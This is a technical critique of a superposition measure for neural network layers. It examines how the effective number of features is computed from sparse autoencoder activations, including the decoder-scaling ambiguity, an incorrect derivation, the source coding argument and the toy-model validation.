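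The effective rank depends on whether one computes it from the covariance matrix or the activation matrix. Suppose a layer's activations have a mean of zero and variances of 9 and 1 along two axes. The covariance matrix gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of about 1.38. The singular values of the activation matrix are proportional to the standard deviations, 3 and 1, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of about 1.75.

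With either matrix, the effective rank of a layer's activations cannot exceed the number of neurons, N. Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank is at most the ordinary rank, which is at most N because the activations lie in an N-dimensional space. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues has the same limit because there are at most N eigenvalues. Neither measure can therefore be used to detect that a layer has more features than neurons. If the pentagon's five features are independent and have equal variance, for example, the activations vary equally along both axes of the plane, so both measures give 2.

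A sparse autoencoder might offer a way around this, since it has more latents than the layer has neurons. Bereska and colleagues tried to use the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix to find latents that always fire together, which may be fragments of one feature. They report that this method cannot detect superposition beyond N, because covariance matrices have rank at most N. That rank limit holds for the layer's activations, for the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and for latents from a purely linear encoder, which cannot create new dimensions, but it does not hold in general for latents that have passed through a ReLU.

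The pentagon is again a counterexample. Suppose exactly one feature is active on each input, always with a value of 1, and all five are equally frequent. The encoder uses the five feature directions, with an offset of −0.309 for each latent. The active feature's latent has a value of 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The two neighbouring latents are 0 because their dot product of 0.309 cancels the offset, and the ReLU sets the other two to 0 because their values are negative. Each feature therefore activates only its own latent. Bereska and colleagues' formula averages the products of latent activations without subtracting their means. This gives five equal eigenvalues, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 5, although the layer has only two neurons. Subtracting the means first lowers both to 4, which is still above N.

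The rank limit is therefore a reason not to count features from the eigenvalues of the layer's own activations, but it does not rule out using the eigenvalues of the latents' activations. Two latents that always have the same activation have shares of ½ each, so the exponential of entropy counts two, whereas their covariance matrix has an effective rank of 1. The lower count would help if the latents were fragments of one feature, but two distinct features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 would also have an effective rank of only 1.22.

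## From autoencoder activations to a superposition ratio

Bereska and colleagues compute the superposition ratio of a layer with N neurons in six steps.

1. Run the network on inputs that resemble its training data, and record the layer's activation vectors.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with D latents on these vectors.
3. Run the vectors through the trained encoder and add up each latent's activations over all samples. Call latent i's total Tᵢ.
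4. Divide each total by the sum of all totals, which gives the activation shares pᵢ = Tᵢ / Σ Tⱼ.
5. Compute the effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), and the superposition ratio, ψ = F/N.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with more samples until F stops changing.

The published formula sums absolute values, which changes nothing because ReLU outputs are never negative. Step 3 should include the encoder's offset b, although one formula in the paper omits it. The usual settings are a dictionary of 4N latents and a penalty strength λ of 0.1, with a separate autoencoder for each layer. Dictionary size and λ both affect F, as a later section explains.

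### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and an autoencoder with five latents, A to E, has these activations on eight inputs:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
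| Total | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The totals add up to 16, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0. These are the four shares from the previous section plus a dead latent, so F is again about 3.36. Dividing by three neurons gives ψ ≈ 1.12, slightly more than one effective feature per neuron.

The procedure adds up the activations across inputs before computing a single entropy. Computing an effective number for each of the eight inputs and averaging the results would instead give 1.30. That average describes how many latents are active at once, which is small in any sparse code, however many latents the layer uses over the whole dataset.

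The example also shows why the number of samples matters. After the first four inputs, the totals are 6, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which gives F ≈ 2.09 and ψ ≈ 0.70. Latent B, which will account for a quarter of the final total, has not fired yet. More samples usually raise F because rare latents have a share of zero until they first fire.

For the language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report that F levels off after about 20,000 text samples. Their appendix lists 20,000 samples in total, so if they checked for the plateau on the same texts, they had little data beyond the point where it begins. Even if F levels off, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start might give a different F. To assess this in their experiments on a small parity task, they trained three to five autoencoders per configuration and reported the mean and standard deviation.

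### Positions in images and text

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image. It outputs a grid with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. Bereska and colleagues treat the channel values at each position as one sample, and N is the number of channels. A layer with 16 channels on an 8-by-8 grid therefore has N = 16 and provides 64 samples per image. They compute the totals by summing activations over all images and positions.

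With this choice, an edge in the top left corner and the same edge in the bottom right count towards the same latent. Treating the whole grid as one vector of 1,024 neurons would let the autoencoder learn a separate latent for each position of the edge.

The drawback is that a latent's share depends on how much of the image its feature covers. Suppose that in every image a latent for grass is active at 50 positions and a latent for a ball at two, with equal strength. The grass latent's total activation is then 25 times the ball latent's, and the two together have an effective number of 1.18. The effective number would be 2 if we instead counted the images in which each latent is active.

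Language models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a layer has one activation vector for each token. For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues cut each text to 512 characters and added up each latent's activations over all token positions in all texts. A latent that is active throughout a French text therefore gets a much larger share than an equally strong latent that fires only on a single name. Long texts also count more than short ones.

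### Other ways to weigh a latent

A latent's total is the number of samples on which it is active times its average activation when active. Doubling either doubles the total. Bereska and colleagues considered several alternatives:

- Counting the samples on which a latent is active ignores how strongly it fires.
- Adding up squared activations gives too much weight to outliers, in their view.
- Taking the largest activation ignores how often the latent fires.
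- The length of a latent's decoder column shows what it could represent but not whether the data ever use it.

All of these can be turned into shares, and the formula for F then works as before. In the worked example, assuming that all decoder columns have length 1, the results are:

| Quantity behind the shares | A | B | C | D | E | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed activations | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 3.36 | 1.12 |
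| Number of active samples | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 | 3.54 | 1.18 |
| Summed squares | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| Largest activation | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 | 3.12 | 1.04 |
| Length of decoder column | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.67 |

The objection to decoder columns is convincing because the dead latent E counts as much as any other latent. If the autoencoder had 50 dead latents, F would rise by almost 50 even though the layer had not changed.

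The choice between the other quantities is less clear. Latent B fires once with an activation of 4, and latent D fires four times with an activation of 0.5. D has four times B's share by frequency, but B has twice D's share by summed activation and 16 times D's share by summed squares. Whether a rare, strong latent should get a larger share than a common, weak one depends on what the count is for. In this example, the choice determines whether ψ is above 1, the value that Bereska and colleagues treat as the boundary of superposition.

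### The length of the decoder columns

Summed activations have a further problem that firing frequency does not. A latent contributes zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction, and for any positive number c,

zᵢdᵢ = (zᵢ/c)(c dᵢ)

If we multiply a latent's decoder column by c and divide its encoder weights and offset by c, every reconstruction stays the same. The latent is still active on the same inputs, but its activations, and therefore their total, are smaller by a factor of c.

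In the worked example, giving the columns of A and B lengths of 4 and 2 reduces their totals to 2 each. All four live latents then have equal shares, so F = 4 and ψ = 1.33. If A's column is instead shrunk to a hundredth of its original length, A's total rises to 800 and F falls to about 1.07, or ψ ≈ 0.36. Rescaling the columns can give F any value above 1 and up to 4 without changing the autoencoder's output.

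Training would exploit this freedom to reduce the L1 penalty. With lengths of 4 and 2 for A and B, the total activation falls from 16 to 8, which halves the penalty without increasing reconstruction error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for fixing the length of every decoder column at 1, as Bricken and colleagues had done. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) mentioned the same ambiguity and remedy before sparse autoencoders were used in interpretability. With unit-length columns, the latent's activation carries all the information about scale, as *PhysSAE* (2026) notes in a study of networks that solve physical equations.

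The AI company Anthropic later used a different convention. In the training method described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), columns can have any length, but the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column:

λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Rescaling a latent does not change this product, so longer columns no longer reduce the penalty. Anthropic's researchers then convert the trained model into an equivalent one with columns of length one. They divide each column by its length and multiply the corresponding encoder weights and offset by the same length.

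Replacing Tᵢ with Tᵢ‖dᵢ‖ applies the same correction to activation shares and makes F independent of how the autoencoder divides scale between activations and columns. Since zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction, each latent's share becomes its fraction of the total length of all these vectors.

Bereska and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder weights together, so lengthening a column also increases the encoder's reading. This prevents exact rescaling but does not determine the column lengths. Suppose a feature always has the value 1 when it is active, and no other feature interferes. A latent with a column of length 1 and no offset has an activation of 1 and reconstructs the feature perfectly. A latent with a column of length 2 and an offset of −1.5 has an activation of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it also reconstructs the feature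 perfectly, with half the penalty. Both latents have an activation of 0 when the feature is absent.

This works only because the feature's value never varies. If the value were 0.9, the second latent would reconstruct it as 0.6. Training a tied autoencoder therefore rewards longer columns mainly for features with nearly constant values. These features then get smaller shares than equally large features whose values vary. Multiplying each activation by its column length removes the discrepancy, so both latents above get a corrected activation of 1.

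The published description of the tied autoencoders includes neither a constraint on column length nor such a correction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, advises researchers to record how they normalise the decoder because normalisation changes the scale of the activations. It can also change the result of this measure. The publication record of Bereska and colleagues' paper lists no code that would show what they did.

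### Are activations an optimal budget?

The main argument for summing activations is based on the L1 penalty. According to Bereska and colleagues, the penalty limits the total activation, so latents compete for shares of it, and each activates only as much as the improvement in reconstruction justifies. A latent's activation would then measure its marginal contribution to the reconstruction, and its share of the total would measure how much of the layer's capacity the feature receives.

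They support this with a formula for the activation of an active latent, Equation 10 in their appendix. In the notation used here, it is

zᵢ = |dᵢ · rᵢ| / λ

where rᵢ is the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained, x − Σ zⱼdⱼ over all j ≠ i. They say that it follows from the conditions for a minimum of the training loss, but it does not.

To derive the correct formula, suppose that each activation can be chosen freely for each input, subject only to being non-negative, and hold all activations except zᵢ fixed. The part of the loss that depends on zᵢ is

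‖rᵢ − zᵢdᵢ‖² + λzᵢ

Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is

−2 dᵢ · rᵢ + 2zᵢ‖dᵢ‖² + λ

Setting this to zero gives

zᵢ = (dᵢ · rᵢ − λ/2) / ‖dᵢ‖²

if dᵢ · rᵢ is greater than λ/2, and otherwise the best activation is zero. The penalty strength λ enters by subtraction, whereas Equation 10 divides by it.

In the earlier shrinkage example, an activation that should be 1 becomes 0.95 at λ = 0.1, with a loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975. Equation 10 instead gives an activation of 10, which makes the reconstruction ten times too large and the loss 81 + 1 = 82. An activation of zero would give a loss of only 1. As λ approaches zero, Equation 10 gives ever larger activations, although the correct activation approaches 1.

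Other work on autoencoders supports the subtraction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with a single latent that should reconstruct 1 but reconstructs ½ at λ = 1, as the correct formula predicts. Equation 10 would give 1, with no shrinkage. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* finds that the penalty lowers activations by a constant amount and sets features weaker than that amount to zero. With a different penalty, λzᵢ², the best activation is dᵢ · rᵢ / (‖dᵢ‖² + λ), so dividing by λ would be roughly right when λ is much larger than ‖dᵢ‖².

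### What remains of the budget argument

The correct condition also contradicts the idea that an activation measures marginal contribution. Since rᵢ − zᵢdᵢ is the final reconstruction error x − x′, the condition for an active latent can be written as

2 dᵢ · (x − x′) = λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the squared error falls if zᵢ increases slightly. At the optimum, this rate is the same for all active latents, whether their activations are 4 or 0.5. If it were higher for one latent than for another, increasing the first latent's activation and reducing the second's could lower the loss.

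One can also ask how much a latent contributes in total. Substituting the optimal activation into the loss shows that using latent i, compared with leaving it silent while the others stay fixed, lowers the loss by

zᵢ²‖dᵢ‖²

With unit columns, this is the squared activation. In the worked example, if the activations are optimal, latent B's single activation of 4 lowers the loss by 16, as much as latent A's four activations of 2 combined. Bereska and colleagues reject squares because they break the linear connection between activations and contributions to the reconstruction, but this calculation shows no such linear connection. Squares are the better measure of total contribution, and using them would make F in the example 2.67. They are still imperfect, because the separate reductions do not generally add up to the overall reduction when the columns overlap.

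Activation can partly be interpreted as a budget. The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation, so latents that could explain the same part of the input compete. Each latent's share of total activation, pᵢ, is exactly its share of the total L1 penalty over the dataset. It therefore measures how much latent i adds to the penalty, but not how much it reduces reconstruction error.

"Price" is a better word than "budget" for λ because total activation has no fixed limit, and an input with larger activations can have a larger total. For each input, some limit on total activation would produce the same optimal code, but that limit differs from input to input.

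The effect of the sparsity penalty also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. With unit columns and λ = 0.1, a latent stays inactive if dᵢ · rᵢ is below 0.05. Doubling all activations in the layer halves this threshold relative to the activations, so the same λ prunes fewer weak latents. Anthropic avoids this by rescaling each dataset so that the average length of an activation vector is the square root of the number of dimensions. Averaging the squared reconstruction error over N dimensions instead of summing it also raises the threshold from λ/2 to λN/2. Comparing F between layers at the same λ therefore requires the same conventions for scaling activations and computing the error, but Bereska and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations.

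An actual autoencoder uses the same encoder for every input. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this can leave a gap between its activations and the optimal ones. For example, suppose two unit columns have a dot product of 0.309, like neighbours in the pentagon, and both features have the value 1. At λ = 0.1, the optimal activations are about 0.96 each. An encoder with an offset of −0.05, which would be right for either feature on its own, gives 1.26 for each because it does not subtract the other latent's contribution.

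The equality of marginal contributions still holds on average. When training has converged, a small change in a latent's offset cannot lower the loss, so for every live latent, whatever its share, the average of 2 dᵢ · (x − x′) over the inputs on which it is active must equal λ.

The argument is also specific to the L1 penalty. In the gated autoencoder proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part of the encoder selects the active latents and another estimates their activations. The penalty applies only to the first part, so a latent's share of total activation is no longer its share of the penalty. A TopK autoencoder limits each input to k active latents, and a latent's share of those places across all inputs is proportional to its firing frequency. The budget argument would therefore favour frequency there, which would raise F from 3.36 to 3.54 in the worked example.

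Even a correct account of how the autoencoder distributes activation among features would not show how much the network relies on a feature. Bereska and colleagues explicitly assume that activation tracks importance, and they say this assumption fails if the autoencoder reconstructs irrelevant details while missing what the computation depends on. The error in Equation 10 remains in the published version. It does not affect their measurements, because the formula for F does not depend on that equation. But it invalidates the derivation meant to single out summed activations, which leaves them as one reasonable convention among several.

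## Does the effective number give the neurons needed to avoid interference?

Bereska and colleagues also interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that a layer needs to encode its features without interference. A layer with ψ = 1 would then be at the limit of what it can encode losslessly, and a layer with ψ = 2 would be simulating two "virtual neurons" for every real one. They define superposition as compression beyond this limit, or lossy compression. If they are right, ψ = 1 is the threshold that separates layers with superposition from layers without it.

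Their argument has four steps:

1. Each latent matches one feature of the network, and its activation share measures how much of the layer's capacity the feature uses.
2. The shares form a probability distribution, like that of a source that sends messages.
3. By Shannon's source coding theorem, one can compress this distribution without loss into e^H equally used channels, and into no fewer.
4. Each channel corresponds to one neuron, so F = e^H neurons are enough to avoid interference and fewer are not.

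The first step depends on the autoencoder's quality, which a later section examines. The other steps concern only the shares, so one can test them by computing F from the true feature values, which a perfect autoencoder would recover.

### What the source coding theorem covers

The source coding theorem in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) applies to a source that emits a long sequence of symbols, drawn independently from the same distribution, which a code turns into bits. If the code uses slightly more than H bits per symbol on average, where H is the source's entropy in base 2, the receiver can recover the sequence with almost no risk of error. If it uses fewer than H bits per symbol, some loss is practically certain.

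For symbols with the four shares from the earlier examples, H is 1.75 bits, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach this limit. A sequence of 1,000 symbols therefore takes about 1,750 bits, compared with 2,000 if every codeword had two bits.

There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of this length, but the source almost always produces one of roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ typical sequences, which is about 3.36¹⁰⁰⁰. Its output is about as varied as that of a source with 3.36 equally common symbols, and 3.36 is the exponential of its entropy. Bereska and colleagues also call F an effective alphabet size, which is accurate for a source of this kind.

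But the size of an alphabet is a number of alternatives, only one of which occurs at a time, whereas all the neurons in a layer have values at once. Converting a number of alternatives into a number of neurons requires assumptions beyond the theorem.

One assumption is that the layer sends a single symbol for each input, but a single input may activate dozens of features, each with its own strength. A latent's share of the activation is the probability that a randomly chosen unit of activation belongs to it, and the layer does not transmit the result of such a choice.

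The argument also assumes that every alternative needs its own neuron. If neurons could only be on or off, two would distinguish four alternatives and ten would distinguish 1,024, so the number needed would grow with the logarithm of F. For neurons with continuous values, Shi and colleagues point out that width alone does not limit the number of distinguishable messages. There is a limit only if precision is finite. If each neuron has a value between −R and R, and differences smaller than δ are unreadable, then N neurons distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)^N messages. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single neuron can distinguish 201 messages.

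Finally, the argument assumes that a layer can save neurons on rare features in the way a code saves bits on rare symbols. The code gives common symbols shorter codewords, which lowers the average over a long sequence from 2 bits per symbol to 1.75. But a layer has the same N neurons for every input, so it needs four neurons to give each of the four alternatives its own, however rare some of them are.

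Lossless coding could thus take log₂ F on-off neurons, a single sufficiently precise neuron, or one dedicated neuron per feature. F equals the number of dedicated neurons only when all features are equally active.

### Eight features in four neurons

Suppose a layer with four neurons represents eight features, each with half the activation share of the one before. Some of the eight feature directions must overlap, since the layer has only four dimensions. But the shares range from about 0.502 to 0.004, which gives F ≈ 3.90 and ψ ≈ 0.97. According to the argument, four neurons would then be just enough to encode these features without interference.

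Shi and colleagues' survey gives a lower bound on interference. If M directions of length 1 share N dimensions, the squared dot products of a direction with all the others add up to at least M/N − 1, averaged over the directions. For eight features in four neurons, this bound is 1, equal to the squared length of each direction. At least one pair must also have a dot product of about 0.38 or more in absolute value.

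If the halving continues, F approaches 4 but never reaches it, so ψ would stay below 1 even with a thousand such features in four neurons. The same problem affects Bereska and colleagues' example of a network that uses 1,000 interpretable features but needs only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. In 50 neurons, each of those 1,000 directions would have squared overlaps with the others that sum to at least 19 on average.

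Interference with rare features adds little to the average error, but it can be severe for the rare features themselves. Suppose the eight features occur independently and have the value 1 when active, with the most common active on 25.6% of inputs and the rarest on 0.2%. If one neuron represents these two in opposite directions, they cancel whenever both are active, so the layer loses the rare feature on about a quarter of the inputs where it occurs. F is low because the rare feature has a small share, and it would be just as low if the layer never lost the feature.

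Part of the claim is correct. If ψ is above 1 and each latent matches one feature, the layer has more features than neurons, so some directions must overlap. This follows from counting and doesn't require the source coding theorem. The converse is false, since ψ can be below 1 with any number of overlapping features.

### Which features are active together

F depends only on each latent's share of total activation. It stays the same if every feature becomes ten times as frequent, or if each latent's activations are shuffled among the inputs. Both changes can affect how many features are active at once, which largely determines how much harm interference does.

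The same value of ψ can occur with no loss of information or with a large loss. Ten equally active features in five neurons each have a share of 0.1, so F = 10 and ψ = 2, whether the features are active one at a time or all together. If exactly one is active on each input, the activation vector always points in one of ten directions, and a decoder can identify the feature and read its value exactly. If all ten are active on every input, with independent values of equal variance, the decoder has to recover ten values from five numbers, and even the best linear decoder leaves at least half of the total variance unexplained.

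If one fixed linear map has to read the features, the required width depends mainly on k, the number of features active at once, which the effective number F does not measure. The required width grows almost as fast as k², and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width proportional to k² log M is enough for any fixed error tolerance, where M is the total number of features. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 features at the same k raises k² log M by about 10%, but it doubles F if the features are equally active. Doubling k quadruples k² log M and does not change F.

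Correlation also changes how many neurons a layer needs. Suppose ten features with equal variance are always active and form five pairs, and each neuron stores the sum of one pair. The sum explains 50% of the variance of each feature in the pair if the two are independent and 95% if their correlation is 0.9, but F is 10 in both cases.

Bereska and colleagues state that they assume features are independent, and acknowledge that entropy does not aggregate information correctly when features are correlated, when several features encode the same thing, or when a combination of features provides information that none provides alone. They suggest finding latents that are fragments of one feature by measuring the mutual information between latents or clustering them by co-occurrence. Merging the fragments would improve the count, but F would still be the same whether the remaining features occurred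 one at a time or all at once.

### Measuring code length directly

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed a measure that does use code length. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a layer's activations. The sender transmits the latents' values for each input, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations approximately. The description length is the number of bits this takes. The decoder also takes bits, but the sender transmits it only once, so its share of the total is negligible for a large dataset.

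To compute the description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues round the latents' values to a finite precision and add up the latents' entropies:

description length = Σ H(zᵢ)

Here H(zᵢ) is the entropy of one latent's values across inputs, measured in bits. F instead uses the entropy of how the total activation divides among the latents. The difference is visible for ten on-off features that occur independently:

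| Inputs on which each feature is active | Average number of active features | F | Description length (bits per input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 |

A feature that is always on with the same value takes no bits to send because the receiver already knows the value. A very rare feature takes few bits because it is almost certainly absent.

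If the sender does not know how often each latent fires, the message takes more bits. Each active latent needs B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to specify which of the D latents it is, so k active latents take about k(B + log₂ D) bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, about 65 of which are active on each token. At 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the values of the layer's 768 neurons directly. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

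The code would also be longer at the other extreme, with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but identifying it would take almost 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, although their formula gives about 2,006. Both totals exceed 1,405 bits, which supports their point that maximum sparsity does not give the shortest description.

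Description length can be used to choose between autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description came from an autoencoder whose latents resembled pen strokes. Denser codes had latents for small fragments of digits, and sparser codes had latents for almost complete digits.

For a fixed set of latents, the sum of their entropies, like F, does not depend on how often latents are active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they want people to be able to understand each latent on its own. Correlation matters when they compare different sets of latents. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can use two latents, one for each feature, or three, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent code always has fewer active latents on average. But if A and B are independent,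 it takes 0.95 bits per input and the two-latent code takes 0.94. If A and B occur together on 9% of inputs, the three-latent code takes only 0.60 bits, while the two-latent code still takes 0.94.

A code can also save bits by using a hierarchy among features. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Encoding birds and other animals as separate latents takes 0.94 bits per input on average, while sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 0.92 bits.

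None of these numbers is a count of features. In the GPT-2 example, one more bit of precision adds 65 bits per token without adding a feature. In the table, ten features take 10 bits to describe when each is active on half of the inputs, but 0.8 bits when each is active on 1%.

Description length also does not support the idea that ψ = 1 is the limit of lossless encoding. At 7 bits per neuron, the 1,405 bits are only 26% of what GPT-2's 768 neurons can hold, even though the autoencoder has 25,000 latents. Because the encoder computes the latents from the layer's activations alone, the latents together cannot contain more information than the activations do. A ψ defined as the information in the latents divided by the information the layer can hold could therefore never exceed 1.

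### Two meanings of lossy compression

Compression is lossy if it discards information needed to recover the original exactly. Rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off between the rate, which is how much information a representation keeps about its input, and the distortion, which is the resulting error.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It estimates how much information a model's activations carry about the input text and about the text the model has to predict. Compression is optimal if the activations keep only the information about the input that helps with the prediction. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model, the activations first gained information about the text to be predicted and then lost information about the input. The number of neurons stayed the same throughout, so a model can become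 more compressed in this sense without changing its width.

The ratio of effective features to neurons, ψ, does not determine whether a layer loses information. In the toy model with five always-active features and two neurons, training kept two equally active features and dropped the other three. This gives F = 2 and ψ = 1, which Bereska and colleagues would classify as lossless, even though the layer has lost three of its five inputs. Three equally active features at 120 degrees to each other in two neurons have a ψ of 1.5, which they would classify as lossy, but a decoder can recover the features exactly if only one is active at a time.

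Bereska and colleagues link their measure to rate-distortion theory by describing the autoencoder as minimising a rate for a given reconstruction error, with total activation as the rate. But a rate is an amount of information, and total activation is not, because rescaling the decoder columns changes it without changing the information in the latents. F also plays no part in the minimisation, since they calculate it only after training.

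Their definition of superposition also conflicts with that of Prieto and colleagues, who count overlapping features as in superposition only if some decoder can closely recover their values. By that definition, a layer in superposition has lost little information about those features.

### F as a comparative measure

Bereska and colleagues make a weaker claim when they discuss their method's limitations. They describe F as a proxy for how diverse a layer's representations are, not a literal count of features, and recommend using it to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings.

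This weaker claim does not depend on the source coding theorem. If F is higher in one network than in another under the same settings, the first network spreads its activation over more latents or spreads it more evenly. Researchers can use this to test whether a training method changes the spread, and in which layers. For layers of the same width, comparing ψ is equivalent to comparing F. For layers of different widths, ψ is the effective number of latents per neuron.

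On this reading, ψ = 1 is no longer the limit of lossless encoding, so ψ = 2 no longer means that a layer encodes twice as much as it can hold without loss. ψ can also change without any change in superposition. Suppose a layer with four neurons represents eight equally active features, so that F = 8 and ψ = 2. If researchers run the same layer on data in which each feature is half as common as the one before, ψ falls to 0.97, although the weights are the same and the eight directions overlap as much as before. Training could cause a similar fall by making some features stronger and others weaker, without removing any.

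Two other numbers would help interpret such a fall. The number of latents that ever fire would indicate whether the layer had lost features or was only using them less evenly. The average number of active latents per input would show whether the code had become sparser. Researchers can compute both from the activations they already need for F.

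## Validation in toy models and compiled programs

A comparative measure still has to rise and fall with superposition. Toy models allow this check because their weights show which features the network represents. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models, estimated ψ for each from its activations, and compared the estimates with reference values calculated from the weights. They also applied the measure to transformers that run short, known programs.

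### One hundred toy models

Each toy model had 20 features and five neurons. Feature i had importance 0.7^i, so the least important feature mattered about a thousandth as much as the most important one. The models differed in sparsity S, from 0.001, where nearly every feature is active on every input, to 0.999, where each is active on one input in a thousand. Such a network keeps only the five most important features when inputs are dense but can represent all 20 when they are sparse, so ψ should rise from 1 to 4 as S increases.

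Bereska and colleagues trained each model to convergence, recorded 10,000 activation vectors, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them with 40 latents and a penalty strength λ of 0.1.

| Measure | Computed from | Agreement with the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure | Toy model weights | r = 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Frobenius ratio | Toy model weights | r = 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Entropy measure | Autoencoder activations | r = 0.94 ± 0.02 |
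| Frobenius ratio | Autoencoder weights | Nonlinear, with values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of 1 to 4 |

The third row is the relevant one for real networks, where only the activations are available. A correlation of 0.94 means that a linear function of the estimates accounts for 88% of the variance in the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to the L1 penalty, because it changes the autoencoder's weights. But the Frobenius ratio was unlikely to work here even without the penalty. It adds up squared column lengths, and researchers choose how many columns an autoencoder has. If all 40 columns had length 1, the ratio would be 40/5 = 8 whatever the toy model represented. The ratio is therefore an easy baseline to beat, and the number of latents that ever fire, or the participation ratio of the same activation shares, would have been a stronger one.

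The ratio in the failed baseline varied across the 100 models, so the autoencoders' columns did not all have length 1. If they had, the ratio would have been the same for every model. The activation shares in this test therefore depended partly on how each autoencoder divided scale between activations and columns.

The autoencoders for the sparsest models also had very little to learn from. At S = 0.999, about 98% of inputs contain none of the 20 features. If the 10,000 samples came from the same distribution as the training data, only about 200 of them contained any feature, and each feature occurred about ten times.

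### Where the reference values come from

Bereska and colleagues say they measured the reference values directly from W. They refer to the matrix WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between feature directions, but give no formula for calculating a number from it.

The two correlations of 0.99 suggest that neither the Frobenius ratio nor the entropy measure was the sole reference value, because a measure correlates with itself at exactly 1. Instead, 0.99 may be the correlation between these two weight-based measures, with each then used as the reference for its own counterpart from the autoencoder. If so, the entropy formula is on both sides of the comparison that gave 0.94, and the test would show that the autoencoder roughly preserves the formula's value, but not that this value is the right count.

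The choice of toy model makes it easy for the weight-based and activation-based versions of the formula to agree. Suppose the weight-based version computes shares from the column lengths, ‖wᵢ‖/Σ‖wⱼ‖. A perfect autoencoder with unit-length columns would have one latent per represented feature, with activation ‖wᵢ‖fᵢ. All the features in a given toy model have the same sparsity and the same distribution of values, so the average of fᵢ is the same for all of them and cancels out of the activation shares, leaving exactly ‖wᵢ‖/Σ‖wⱼ‖.

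The test therefore does not cover features with unequal frequencies, where the entropy formula differs most from a plain count. None of the 100 toy models contains a case like the earlier example of eight features in four neurons, each feature half as active as the one before, where ψ was 0.97. A toy model whose feature frequencies follow a power law, like those that Guo and colleagues trained, would provide such a case.

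The decaying importance also helps the two weight-based measures agree, because it makes a dense network more likely to drop features entirely. If all features were equally important, the network could store evenly weighted mixtures of all of them, and the two measures would disagree, as the Frobenius norm and the participation ratio did in the earlier 400-feature case.

An independent reference would be the number of features that a decoder can recover. The packing degree of Shi and colleagues measures this for a stated decoder and tolerance, but it excludes features that do not overlap, so it would be zero for the dense models. Counting all recoverable features and dividing by N would be better here. Because the experimenter generates the feature values, this requires no autoencoder or entropy estimate.

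The test also has a confound, because the 100 models differ only in sparsity and the reference value increases with sparsity. Any number that rose steadily with the sparsity of the data would do well, even if it had nothing to do with superposition. One could check for this with networks that have as many neurons as features and so do not need superposition. Bal trained such networks, with 20 features and 20 neurons, and found that each feature got its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels he tried, from 0 to 0.99. If the autoencoder estimate stayed near ψ = 1 across networks like these, the confound would be much less of a worry. Bereska and colleagues do not report such a control.

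Bal's networks reached that result only after longer training. In his first run, of 1,500 steps, he classified about 8% of the features as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95 and about 82% at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, he classified none as superposed. A rare feature occurs in few training batches, so the network is slow to learn a clean direction for it. The exact percentages are doubtful because Bal's dimensionality formula has the error described earlier, but the same formula gave a very different result after more training.

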